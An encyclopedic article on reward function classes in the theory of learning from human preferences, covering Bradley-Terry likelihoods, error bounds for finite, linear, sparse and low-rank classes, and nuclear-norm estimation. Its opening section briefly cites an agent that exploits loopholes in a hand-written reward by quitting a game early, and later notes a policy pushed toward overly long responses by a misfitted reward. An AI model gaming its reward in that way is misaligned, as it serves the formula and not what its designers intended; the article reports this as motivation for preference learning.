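# Low-rank and Sobolev reward function classes in the theory of learning from human preferences

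## Learning a reward function from comparisons, and why its class must be restricted

Low-rank and Sobolev reward function classes are two assumptions that theorists make about human preferences when they study how a machine could learn them from examples. The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models and other systems toward what people want. People choose the output they prefer from each pair they are shown. An algorithm then fits a reward function, which gives every output a number, so that the numbers match the choices. Further training steers the system toward outputs with high reward.

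Any finite list of choices is consistent with infinitely many reward functions. Proving something about the fitted reward on outputs that nobody compared therefore requires assuming in advance that the true reward belongs to a limited set of functions, called the reward function class or hypothesis class. A low-rank class contains rewards that combine a few patterns shared by many users or contexts, while a Sobolev class contains rewards that change smoothly as the response changes.

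### The data and the likelihood

Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that hand-written rewards tend to go wrong because success is hard to define for a household robot or a car in city traffic, and an agent that maximises an imperfect formula exploits its loopholes, for instance by quitting a game early to avoid negative rewards. Demonstrations avoid the need for a formula, but they require someone who can do the task well, and in general they do not uniquely determine the underlying reward. Comparisons are easier for people to provide than demonstrations, and Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that annotators also find it easier to compare two answers than to give either one an absolute score.

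One data point consists of a prompt $x$, two responses $y$ and $y'$, and a record of which response the person chose. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links the choice to the reward $r$:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, each response has a 50 percent chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 between the rewards gives the better response a 73 percent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 percent. The model therefore represents human inconsistency as noise that decreases as the gap widens.

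Given $n$ independent comparisons, write $y_i$ for the response that the person chose in comparison $i$ and $y_i'$ for the one they passed over. The log-likelihood of a candidate reward is

$$\ell_n(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i) - r(x_i,y_i')\big),$$

and maximum likelihood selects the function $\hat r$ in the class that makes this sum largest. A term is close to zero when $r$ puts the chosen response well above the other. When $r$ ranks the pair the wrong way round by a wide margin, the term falls roughly in proportion to the margin, so confident mistakes cost a lot.

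### What comparisons leave open

The likelihood depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt, so adding any function $b(x)$ of the prompt alone to $r$ leaves it unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to one constant per prompt, and no amount of such data can show whether all the responses to a given prompt are excellent or all are poor. Comparisons do constrain the scale of $r$, because doubling $r$ changes the predicted probabilities.

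The missing constants do not matter for training a policy (the system's rule for choosing responses). RLHF usually maximises reward minus a penalty for straying from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically the model before this stage of training. The optimum has the form $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(\eta\, r(x,y))$, where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. A shift $b(x)$ multiplies the weight of every response to $x$ by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one. The shifted reward therefore yields the same policy, as Wu and colleagues note, and every error bound in the theory has to concern reward differences.

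The same ambiguity appears in the older version of the problem, where each item has its own score and there is no prompt. Draw a graph with an edge between any two items that someone compared. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) bounds the error in the difference between two items' scores. The leading term of the bound grows with the square root of the effective resistance between the items, which is the resistance measured between them if every edge were a resistor. This resistance is small when many short paths connect the two items. If no path connects them, it is infinite, and the comparisons give no information about the difference. Responses to different prompts are never compared, so each prompt forms a disconnected piece of the graph, and the scores in each piece can be shifted by a separate constant without changing the comparison probabilities.

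Learning a separate score for each response also gives no information about responses that nobody has compared. To generalize to new responses, the reward must be a function whose values at different points constrain one another.

### The bound for a finite class

Suppose that the class $\mathcal{R}$ is finite, that its functions take values between 0 and 1, and that it contains the true reward $r^*$, an assumption known as realizability. Maximum likelihood then has an error of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/n$, where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of functions in the class.

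The first step compares likelihoods. For a candidate $r$, let $p_i$ be the probability that it assigns to one fixed response winning comparison $i$, and let $p_i^*$ be the true probability. Take the likelihood of the observed choices under $r$, divide by their likelihood under $r^*$, and take the square root. For a single comparison the expected value of this quantity is $1 - H_i^2/2$, where $H_i^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the two predictions, a measure of difference that is never smaller than $(p_i - p_i^*)^2$. Over $n$ comparisons the factors multiply, so the expectation is at most $\exp(-\tfrac12\sum_i H_i^2)$. A candidate whose predictions are wrong therefore has an exponentially small chance of matching the truth's likelihood. Adding up these chances over all candidates costs a factor of $|\mathcal{R}|$, which becomes $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ once one takes logarithms. Now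 realizability enters: since $r^*$ is in the class, $\hat r$ has at least as high a likelihood as $r^*$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it follows that

$$\sum_{i=1}^n (\hat p_i - p_i^*)^2 \;\le\; 2\log\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}.$$

The second step turns errors in probability into errors in reward. For gaps between $-1$ and $1$ the logistic curve has slope at least $1/(2e)$, so an error in the gap is at most $2e$ times the error in the probability, and its square at most $4e^2$ times the squared error. The third step uses a concentration inequality to pass from the $n$ pairs in the data to a fresh pair drawn in the same way. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, carry the constants through, for data that arrive over many rounds. For one fixed sample of $n$ independent comparisons their argument gives

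$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\hat\Delta - \Delta^*\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \frac{24e^2 \log(2|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\Delta = r(x,y) - r(x,y')$. Wu and colleagues had earlier printed a smaller constant, $6e$, but their proof multiplies a squared error by $2e$ where the slope bound calls for $4e^2$. The rate is the same either way.

With 1,000 candidate rewards and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound requires about 188,000 comparisons for a typical error of 0.1 in the reward gap. With a million candidates it requires about 310,000, so a class a thousand times larger needs only about two thirds more comparisons. The constants are worst-case and surely pessimistic, and they depend heavily on the range of the reward. If gaps can be as large as $B$, the factor grows roughly like $e^{2B}$, because nearly unanimous choices reveal little about how large a gap is.

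The guarantee also holds only for pairs that resemble the data, but a policy trained on $\hat r$ may favour responses that were rare in the data. Wu and colleagues address this with the penalty in the policy's objective. With rewards between 0 and 1, the optimal policy gives no response more than $e^{\eta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Therefore, if the data cover the reference policy well, the trained policy's shortfall is again of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|/n$, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially in $\eta$.

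### Infinite classes, and two kinds of error

Real reward models have continuous parameters, but one crude way to treat the class as finite is to count the bits that store them. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, suggest reading $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ as a parameter count. A network with $N$ weights of 32 bits each can represent at most $2^{32N}$ functions, so $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ is at most $32N$. With a billion weights, the bound above requires about four trillion comparisons to guarantee a squared error below 1, which a constant reward achieves with no data. Counting weights therefore does not explain why large reward models learn from the far smaller datasets that people can supply.

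Covering numbers are a finer measure. Say that two reward functions lie within $\epsilon$ of each other if their values differ by at most $\epsilon$ at every prompt and response. The covering number $N(\epsilon, \mathcal{R})$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\epsilon$ that together contain the whole class, and its logarithm is the metric entropy. Moving a reward by $\epsilon$ changes the log-likelihood of one comparison by at most $2\epsilon$, so one can run the finite-class argument on the centres of the balls and pay a small price for the replacement. The error is then of order

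$$\frac{\log N(\epsilon,\mathcal{R})}{n} + \epsilon,$$

for whichever $\epsilon$ makes the sum smallest. Both Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues prove their results for finite classes and rely on arguments of this kind for the extension. A class with a fixed number of bounded parameters has metric entropy that grows only like the logarithm of $1/\epsilon$, so the rate stays close to $1/n$. For richer classes the entropy grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$, and the rate is slower.

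The analysis above bounds the estimation error, which comes from having finite data. If realizability fails, there is also an approximation error, which is the distance between the true reward and the best function in the class. More comparisons do not reduce this error. Enlarging the class does, but it also raises the estimation error.

There is some reason to restrict the class of rewards and leave behaviour unrestricted. In learning from demonstrations, theorists have often assumed that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small class. Joshi and colleagues argue that this assumption is too strong, because it is harder to model how particular students write solutions to mathematics problems than to model what makes a solution correct. They prove that, when the demonstrator is optimal, assuming a finite class of rewards is strictly weaker than assuming a finite class of policies. They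 learn from correct answers rather than comparisons, but their rate is also of order $\log|\mathcal{R}|$ over the number of examples.

### Why some restriction is unavoidable

With no restriction on the reward class, maximum likelihood can fit the data perfectly while leaving the reward on new prompts completely undetermined. If each pair appears once in the data, a reward can score every chosen response far above the rejected one, and the likelihood approaches its maximum as these gaps go to infinity.

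Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, show that no method can avoid this in a simplified setting where every response is either good (reward 1) or bad (reward 0). The learner receives $n$ prompts, each with a slate of $K$ responses sampled from a reference policy and a label for every response. It must then pick a good response from a fresh slate for a new prompt. The reference policy produces a good response with at least some fixed probability, so a long enough slate almost always contains one.

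The alignment dimension measures the complexity of a reward class. A class shatters a set of $D$ triples, each a prompt with two responses, if for each of the $2^D$ ways of choosing one winner per triple, some reward in the class makes all the winners good and all the losers bad. The alignment dimension is the largest $D$ for which the class shatters some set of $D$ triples, or infinite if there is no largest $D$. A class is learnable in this setting exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

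The lower bound uses pairs whose winners give no information about one another. Suppose the class shatters $D \ge 4nK^2$ pairs, and a fair coin decides the winner of each. The training data contain $nK$ responses, so they include responses from at most $nK$ pairs. With probability at least 3/4, every response on the test slate comes from a pair that does not appear in the data. The coin for that pair is independent of everything the learner has seen, so whichever response it picks is bad half the time, and its average error is at least 3/8. If the dimension is infinite, enough such pairs exist for any $n$ and $K$, so no finite amount of data lowers this bound. The class of all reward functions on infinitely many prompts has infinite dimension.

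In the other direction, Hanneke and colleagues train a comparator to tell the good response from the bad one in a mixed pair, then run a tournament among the slate's responses. If the comparator decides every mixed pair correctly, a good response beats all the bad ones, while a bad response can beat only other bad ones, so the overall winner is good. To reach an error rate of $\alpha$, the method needs on the order of $K^2 D/\alpha$ slates, up to logarithmic factors and a term for the confidence level.

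One example shows why the dimension counts pairs rather than single rewards. Each prompt has two responses. The first is good under every reward in the class, and the second can be good or bad independently at each prompt. The class has infinite VC dimension, the standard measure of complexity for yes-or-no classification. Yet its alignment dimension is 0, and a learner with no data succeeds by picking the first response whenever it is on the slate. The difficulty of learning depends on how freely the class can vary the answers to comparisons, and variation that never changes which response to pick does not make learning harder.

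The theorem assumes binary rewards, realizability and a label on every response, so it does not cover Bradley-Terry data. Hanneke and colleagues leave real-valued rewards learned from comparisons as an open problem. The coin-flip argument still seems to hold, since a noisy choice between two responses carries no more information about a pair outside the data than clean labels do, but the sufficiency half of the theorem would need a new proof.

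In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) object that bounds based on the complexity of the class are impossible to compute when that complexity is unknown. They instead bound the error in the model's parameters, using a linear approximation around the learned values, and place no limit on the complexity of the class. This could well be more useful to someone who already has a trained network. It is less clear that it avoids the need for a restriction, because fixing a model with a given set of parameters already rules out most reward functions.

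### Fixed features, shared patterns, smoothness

The oldest restriction makes the reward a weighted sum of $d$ measurable features of a prompt and response. The features are chosen in advance, so learning means finding the $d$ weights. Each comparison gives information about all responses that share the relevant features. However, the chosen features may omit something people care about.

In a low-rank class, the features are learned from the data, but many people must share them. Each user or context has its own reward function, which is a weighted combination of the same few features. One person's comparisons therefore help predict another's, even if the two disagree about almost everything, as long as they differ only in how they weight those features.

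A smoothness restriction assumes that the reward changes gradually across a space in which nearby responses are similar, so a comparison at one point is informative about its neighbours. It requires a way to place responses in that space, but no list of features or large group of users. Sobolev classes make "gradually" precise by limiting the average size of the reward's derivatives. The amount of data needed to learn the reward depends on how smooth it is and how many dimensions the space has.

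## Linear reward models as the baseline

A linear reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of $d$ known features $\phi_j(x,y)$, with only the weights $\theta_j$ left to learn:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \theta^\top \phi(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \theta_j\, \phi_j(x,y).$$

A feature can be something a person would name, such as the length of the response. For language models, theorists usually use features that are harder to interpret, namely the numbers a pretrained network without its last layer outputs for the prompt and response. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) lists the dimension of these vectors for several models, including 768 for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. The reward is linear in the weights, but the features can be any function of the text.

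### Logistic regression on feature differences

For each comparison, let $z_i = \phi(x_i,y_i) - \phi(x_i,y_i')$ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is then $\sum_i \log\sigma(\theta^\top z_i)$, the same as for logistic regression with $z_i as the input. A feature with the same value for every response to a prompt, such as the prompt's topic, cancels out of $z_i$, so comparisons do not determine its weight.

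The average negative log-likelihood has the matrix of second derivatives

$$H(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma'(\theta^\top z_i)\, z_i z_i^\top .$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is always positive and no matrix $z_i z_i^\top$ has a negative eigenvalue, so the function is convex. Every local minimum is therefore global, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a suboptimal one.

The negative log-likelihood still has no minimum if some weight vector ranks every training pair correctly. Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada (2024), in *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression*, explain that this is the only case without a minimum, provided the inputs span all $d$ dimensions. Most of the theory avoids the problem by limiting $\theta$ to length at most $W$ and every feature vector to length at most $L$, so no reward gap can exceed $G = 2LW$.

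### Entropy, rate and the early bound

These limits also determine the size of the class. About $(1 + 2W/\rho)^d$ balls of radius $\rho$ are enough to cover all weight vectors of length at most $W$, and moving $\theta$ by $\rho$ changes the reward by at most $L\rho$. Setting $\rho = \epsilon/L$ gives

$$\log N(\epsilon, \mathcal{R}) \;\le\; d\,\log\!\left(1 + \frac{G}{\epsilon}\right).$$

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reaches the same order, $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, with a closely related count of the preference probabilities the class can produce. With $\epsilon = 1/n$, the general bound for infinite classes gives a squared error of order $d\log n/n$. A direct analysis of logistic regression removes the logarithm and gives $d/n$, which is the minimax rate, meaning no estimator's worst-case error falls faster.

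Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, gave an early version of this result for RLHF. Let $\Sigma = \frac1n\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$ be the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the data. Leaving out a small regularization term, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_\Sigma^2 \;\le\; C\,\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2 + e^{G} + e^{-G}},$$

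where $C$ is a constant and $\|v\|_\Sigma^2 = v^\top\Sigma v$. (The lemma as printed has half of $G$ in the exponents, but its proof supports $G$.) Multiplying out the left-hand side gives $\frac1n\sum_i(\hat\theta^\top z_i - \theta^{*\top} z_i)^2$, the average squared error in the reward gap over the pairs in the data. The bound therefore allows the weights to be badly wrong in directions that the comparisons rarely tested.

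The proof compares the curvature of the loss with the noise in its gradient. The curvature is at least $\gamma\Sigma$ everywhere in the class, where $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at the largest possible gap. The noise is the gradient at the true weights, which has mean zero. Its squared size in the $\Sigma^{-1}$ norm is about $d/n$, because each of the $d$ directions contributes about $1/n$. The fitted weights can therefore be at most about $\sqrt{d/n}/\gamma$ from the true weights, the distance at which the curvature outweighs this gradient.

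In large samples, the covariance of $\hat\theta$ is about $H^{-1}/n$. Since $\sigma'$ is at most $1/4$, the average squared error in the gap is at least about $4d/n$. For the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, a typical error of 0.1 requires about 1.6 million comparisons even in the best case.

### The exponential constant

The factor $1/\gamma^2$ is about 91 when gaps can reach 2, and about 164,000 when they can reach 6. Part of this growth comes from the proof, which treats every choice as equally noisy. Nearly unanimous choices vary little, and the large-sample formula, which accounts for this, has a factor of at most $1/\gamma$. That factor is still exponential in $G$, and no proof can remove this growth, because large gaps are hard to tell apart. With a gap of 6 the worse response wins about once in 400 comparisons, and with a gap of 7 about once in 1,100, so telling the two gaps apart takes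 thousands of comparisons of the same pair.

How much the whole estimate suffers depends on whether the data also contain pairs with small reward gaps. Chardon and colleagues show that the exponential factor is far too pessimistic when the inputs are Gaussian, though some exponential dependence is unavoidable if the inputs are assumed only to have light tails. With Gaussian inputs and a true weight vector of length $R$, roughly a fraction $1/R$ of the pairs have a gap below 1, and these pairs supply most of the information. Chen and Mazumdar (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Estimator and Improved Error Rate for the MLE*, show that the minimax error in $\theta$ itself is then of order $\sqrt{Rd/n} + \sqrt{R^3/n}$, which is polynomial in $R$.

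The first term comes from the direction of $\theta$ and the second from its length. The relative error in the direction is of order $\sqrt{d/(nR)}$, so large rewards make the direction easier to learn and the length harder. A policy that picks the highest-scoring response needs only the direction. The length matters under the usual penalty for deviating from the reference policy, since doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling $\eta$. Chen and Mazumdar give evidence that maximum likelihood overestimates the length by order $R^2d/n$, which would make the trained policy deviate further from the reference policy than its designer intended.

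Feature differences from a language model need not be Gaussian, and one response is often plainly better than the other. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that earlier guarantees become vacuous in such cases, and avoids the exp(R_max) factor with an algorithm that chooses which pairs to show people.

### Greedy and pessimistic policies

A small average error on the data does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues show this with an example of four responses to a single prompt. Each response has three features, but the third is always zero. The true weights on the other two are $-1$ and $0.1$.

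| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

The data contain $n-1$ comparisons of A with B and a single comparison of B with C. A and B differ only in the second feature, so the data determine its weight accurately. The estimated weight on the first feature depends on the single comparison of B with C. B has a 27 percent chance of winning it, in which case maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive. A greedy policy, which takes the response with the highest estimated reward, then picks A or B and loses at least 1 compared with D. Its expected loss stays above 0.1 however large $n$ is.

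A pessimistic policy uses the bound on $\hat\theta$ to form a confidence set of weight vectors. It scores each option by the lowest reward that any vector in the set assigns it, and picks the option with the highest score. With high probability the set contains the true weights, so A and B score no higher than their true rewards, which are both close to $-1$. C scores exactly 0 because its features are zero. The score of D depends only on the second weight and approaches 0.1 as $n$ grows, so the policy eventually picks D. The policy can estimate D's reward without any comparisons involving D, because A and B were compared and differ in exactly the feature that D has.

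In general, the pessimistic policy falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}}\;\cdot\;\Big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\phi(x,\pi^*(x)) - v\big)\Big\|_2 .$$

The second factor measures coverage. It is large when the average features of the optimal policy point in a direction that few comparisons tested. Comparisons reveal only differences, so the factor needs a fixed vector $v$ as a reference point. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. The data need to cover only the optimal policy, so poor data about bad responses do not weaken the guarantee. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ over all problems whose coverage factor (with $v = 0$) is at most $\Lambda$.

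The coverage condition in Chen and Tan (2024), *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, is that every feature difference between two responses to the same prompt is a linear combination of feature differences between responses that were compared. If this condition fails, there are two weight vectors such that no method can do well on both, even with unlimited data. If it holds, and each prompt has a unique best response, their algorithm's expected shortfall decreases exponentially in $n$. This is consistent with the $\sqrt{d/n}$ lower bound, which concerns problems where the best response is ahead by a margin that shrinks as $n$ grows. It is also consistent with the example above, because Chen and Tan hold each pair's share of the data fixed, while in the example the share of the pair B and C falls to zero.

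Zhu and colleagues note that it may not be possible to implement their pessimistic algorithm directly when the reward is a neural network. They regard the penalty for deviating from the reference policy as a practical substitute. Wu and colleagues' guarantee holds with that penalty and without explicit pessimism.

### When few features matter

One way to reduce the dependence on $d$ is to assume that only $m$ of the $d$ weights are non-zero. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, motivate this with a person choosing a smartphone, who may care about price, camera and interface and ignore everything else. They prove that the minimax rate falls from $d/n$ to

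$$\frac{m\log(d/m)}{n}.$$

The logarithm appears because the relevant features are unknown and there are roughly $(d/m)^m$ sets to choose from. Ignoring constants, the rate implies about eleven times fewer comparisons when 100 of 4,096 features are relevant.

Trying every set of $m$ features achieves this rate but is computationally infeasible. A practical alternative is to add a penalty $\beta\sum_j|\theta_j|$ to the loss, which keeps the problem convex and sets many weights to exactly zero. With $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, Yao and colleagues prove an error bound of order $\sqrt{m\log d/n}$ in general. The bound improves to $m\log d/n$ if no small group of features is nearly redundant in the data, a condition that the hidden units of a language model may well violate.

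On synthetic data with 100 features, the penalized estimator beat plain maximum likelihood, most clearly when few weights were non-zero or comparisons were scarce. Yao and colleagues then trained reward models on human preference data. When they trained all the parameters of Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B and penalized only the last layer, accuracy on held-out comparisons rose by 0.9 percent. They took this gain from the peak of a curve fitted across penalty strengths, which probably overstates it. They also froze Llama and trained only the 2,048 weights of its last layer, which is the more relevant test for the linear model. The penalty then improved accuracy by at least 3 percent, without any tuning of $\beta$.

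This is weaker evidence that preferences are sparse than it may seem, because the baseline had no penalty and any reasonable penalty might have helped. With 800 comparisons and 2,048 weights, some weight vector will almost always rank every training pair correctly, so the unpenalized likelihood has no maximum. On one of the two datasets, the fitted model kept about 4.5 percent of the weights with 800 comparisons and 7.5 percent with 3,200, so the fit had not converged to a fixed set of relevant features. Sparsity also depends on the choice of coordinates, since rotating the feature space can make a sparse weight vector dense without changing the class of linear rewards.

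### One weight vector, fixed features

The linear model, sparse or not, assumes that everyone shares one weight vector. Suppose that length, in hundreds of words, is the only feature, and that one user gives it a weight of 2 and another a weight of $-2$. When two responses differ by 100 words, the first user picks the longer one 88 percent of the time and the second 12 percent. If each supplies half the data, the pooled choices split evenly and the fitted weight is zero. The model then wrongly predicts that both users are indifferent to length, and more data doesn't correct the error. If the first user supplies three quarters of the data, the fitted weight is about 0.8, and the second user gets long responses despite preferring short ones. A separate linear model for each user would fit perfectly, but $U$ users would require learning $Ud$ weights. Low-rank classes also let preferences differ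 between users, but with fewer parameters.

The other assumption is that the designer knows the right features in advance. Suppose everyone has the same reward, $-(\ell-3)^2$, where $\ell$ is again the length in hundreds of words, so the ideal length is 300 words. If the data cover lengths from 100 to 500 words symmetrically, the fitted weight on $\ell$ is zero. The model then predicts that people choose a 300-word response over a 500-word one half the time, although they would do so 98 percent of the time. If the data stop at 300 words, the fitted weight is positive, and a policy that maximizes the estimated reward produces the longest responses it can. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* proves a bound for RLHF in which this approximation error appears as an added constant.

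Adding $\ell^2$ as a second feature lets a linear model represent this reward, because $-(\ell-3)^2 = -\ell^2 + 6\ell - 9$ and the constant cancels in comparisons. But choosing that feature requires knowing that the curve is a parabola, whereas using a Sobolev class requires only assuming that it is smooth.

Developers usually train the features together with the weights instead. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to rewards that are nonlinear in their parameters, but the extended bound contains a term that depends on the reward's curvature in those parameters and does not vanish as $n$ grows. They leave open how to remove this term.

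## Low-rank reward classes: definition, size and estimation

The two users who weighted length by 2 and −2 disagree about every pair of responses that differ in length, yet their rewards are multiples of the same function. Put such rewards in a table with a row for each user and a column for each response. Every row is a multiple of one pattern, so the table has rank 1. More generally, a table has rank at most $k$ when every row is a weighted sum of the same $k$ patterns:

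$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{uj}\, f_j(x,y).$$

A low-rank reward class contains all rewards of this form for some small $k$. The learner has to estimate both the patterns $f_j$ and the weights from the data.

The rank can exceed the number of things people care about. Suppose users care only about a response's length $\ell$, but each user has a different ideal length $c_u$, so that the reward is $-(\ell - c_u)^2 = -\ell^2 + 2c_u\ell - c_u^2$. The last term is the same for all responses, so it cancels when a user compares two of them. The remaining terms are multiples of $\ell^2$ and $\ell$, so the table has rank 2. Fan, Kwon and Zhu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Ranking with Heterogeneous Preferences*, start from a more general version of this example, in which each item has a few hidden features and each user's score is some smooth function of them. A weighted sum of a few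 fixed functions, such as polynomials, approximates a smooth function well, so the table is approximately low-rank.

### Which matrix has low rank

Theorists apply the term "low-rank reward" to several different matrices. The simplest is the users-by-responses table, which Lu and Negahban (2014) study in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*. It requires no features of users or responses, but it gives no score to a response outside the table. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) effectively uses a rank-one table, in which a worker's score for an item is the item's reward times the worker's reliability, a number between −1 and 1. A worker with reliability near zero chooses almost at random, and one with negative reliability tends to choose the worse item. Reversing the sign of every reliability and every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged,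 so identifying the good items requires a further assumption, such as that most workers are reliable.

If the designer has a vector $a_u$ of $p$ user features, such as age and education, and a vector $\phi(x,y)$ of $q$ response features, the reward can take the bilinear form

$$r_u(x,y) = a_u^\top \Theta\, \phi(x,y),$$

where $\Theta$ is an unknown $p \times q$ matrix of rank at most $k$. This model can predict the preferences of a new user from that user's features.

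When user features are unavailable, $a_u$ can be a vector with a 1 in position $u$ and zeros elsewhere. Row $u$ of $\Theta$ is then that user's weight vector, $\theta_u = Bw_u$. The matrix $B$ combines the response features into $k$ new ones that all users share, and $w_u$ contains the user's $k$ weights. *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Guo and Moothedath, 2026) uses this form with tasks in place of users. Its example is a fleet of robots that all aim to save energy, stay safe and finish their missions, but weigh these aims differently.

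A fourth kind of matrix describes a single reward function. Its rows are the states of an environment and its columns are the available actions, so low rank means that a few patterns over actions recur in many states. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study a reward that changes over time and look for the smallest set of unknown features whose weighted sums reproduce it at every time step. They learn the reward from an agent's behaviour rather than from comparisons.

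Two other uses of low rank are largely unrelated to these. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an efficient way to fine-tune a network, restricts the change in each weight matrix to low rank, but this does not impose low rank on the rewards the network computes for different users. Low-rank transition models restrict the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which describe the environment and not anyone's preferences.

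### Parameters and metric entropy

A $p \times q$ matrix of rank $k$ is a product $AB^\top$, where $A$ has $pk$ entries and $B$ has $qk$. Replacing $A$ by $AR$ and $B^\top$ by $R^{-1}B^\top$, for any invertible $k\times k$ matrix $R$, gives the same product, so $k^2$ of the $pk+qk$ entries are redundant. The class therefore has $k(p+q-k)$ free parameters. With 50 user features and the 768-dimensional embedding of the smallest GPT-2, an unrestricted $\Theta$ has 38,400 free parameters, while one of rank 5 has 4,065.

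*Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* (Candès and Plan, 2010) shows that no method can recover every matrix of rank at most $k$ from fewer than $k(p+q-k)$ linear measurements. Fix two matrices $P$ and $Q$, each with $k$ orthonormal columns. The matrices of the form $PX^\top - YQ^\top$ make up a space of dimension $k(p+q-k)$. With fewer measurements than that, some non-zero matrix in this space gives zero on all of them, so $PX^\top$ and $YQ^\top$ are different matrices of rank at most $k$ that agree on every measurement. The reward gap in a comparison is a linear measurement of $\Theta$. In the example, 4,064 comparisons would therefore always leave two different matrices of rank at most 5 with the same reward gaps on the whole dataset, even if people reported the gaps without noise.

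The metric entropy is almost proportional to the parameter count. Candès and Plan write a matrix as $P\Sigma Q^\top$, where $\Sigma$ contains the $k$ singular values, and cover the three factors separately with balls of radius $\epsilon/3$. For matrices whose squared entries sum to at most 1, multiplying the three covering numbers gives at most $(9/\epsilon)^{k(p+q+1)}$ balls. *On the Performance of Amplitude-Based Models for Low-Rank Matrix Recovery* (2025) restates the lemma and uses the same construction for a related set of matrices. If instead the root of the sum of squares is at most $W$, and the lengths of $a_u$ and $\phi$ multiply to at most $L$, the same rescaling as for linear rewards gives

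$$\log N(\epsilon,\mathcal{R}) \;\le\; k(p+q+1)\,\log\frac{9WL}{\epsilon}.$$

The general bound for infinite classes implies that maximum likelihood over this class has a squared error in the reward gap of order $k(p+q)/n$, up to a logarithmic factor. By the large-sample formula from the linear case, a typical error of 0.1 in the gap requires at least about 15 million comparisons for the unrestricted matrix and 1.6 million for rank 5. A single linear reward for all users, with 768 weights, would require about 300,000. Letting preferences depend on 50 user features multiplies the number of comparisons needed by 50 without the rank restriction and by about 5 with it.

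This argument assumes that we can find the highest-likelihood matrix of rank at most $k$. Finding it is hard in general because the set of such matrices is not convex. For example, the average of two rank-one matrices usually has rank 2.

### Penalizing the nuclear norm

One solution is to search over all matrices but add a convex penalty that favours low rank. The nuclear norm $\|\Theta\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $\Theta$. A matrix of rank $k$ has only $k$ non-zero singular values, so the nuclear norm does for rank what the penalty $\sum_j|\theta_j|$ does for sparsity. The estimator minimizes

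$$-\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \log\sigma\big(\langle X_i, \Theta\rangle\big) + \lambda\|\Theta\|_*,$$

where $\langle X_i,\Theta\rangle$ is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. A standard algorithm alternates between a gradient step on the likelihood and a step that reduces every singular value by a fixed amount, setting the smallest ones to exactly zero. The designer does not have to know the rank, but has to choose $\lambda$.

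Lu and Negahban prove a guarantee for this estimator on a table of $p$ users and $q$ items. Let $m=(p+q)/2$, and suppose that no reward exceeds $\alpha$ in size. With high probability, the average squared error over all entries of the table is at most

$$C\,\big(2+e^{2\alpha}+e^{-2\alpha}\big)^2\; \frac{k\,m\log m}{n}.$$

The factor in brackets is the same as $1/\gamma$ in the linear model, with $2\alpha$ as the largest possible gap.

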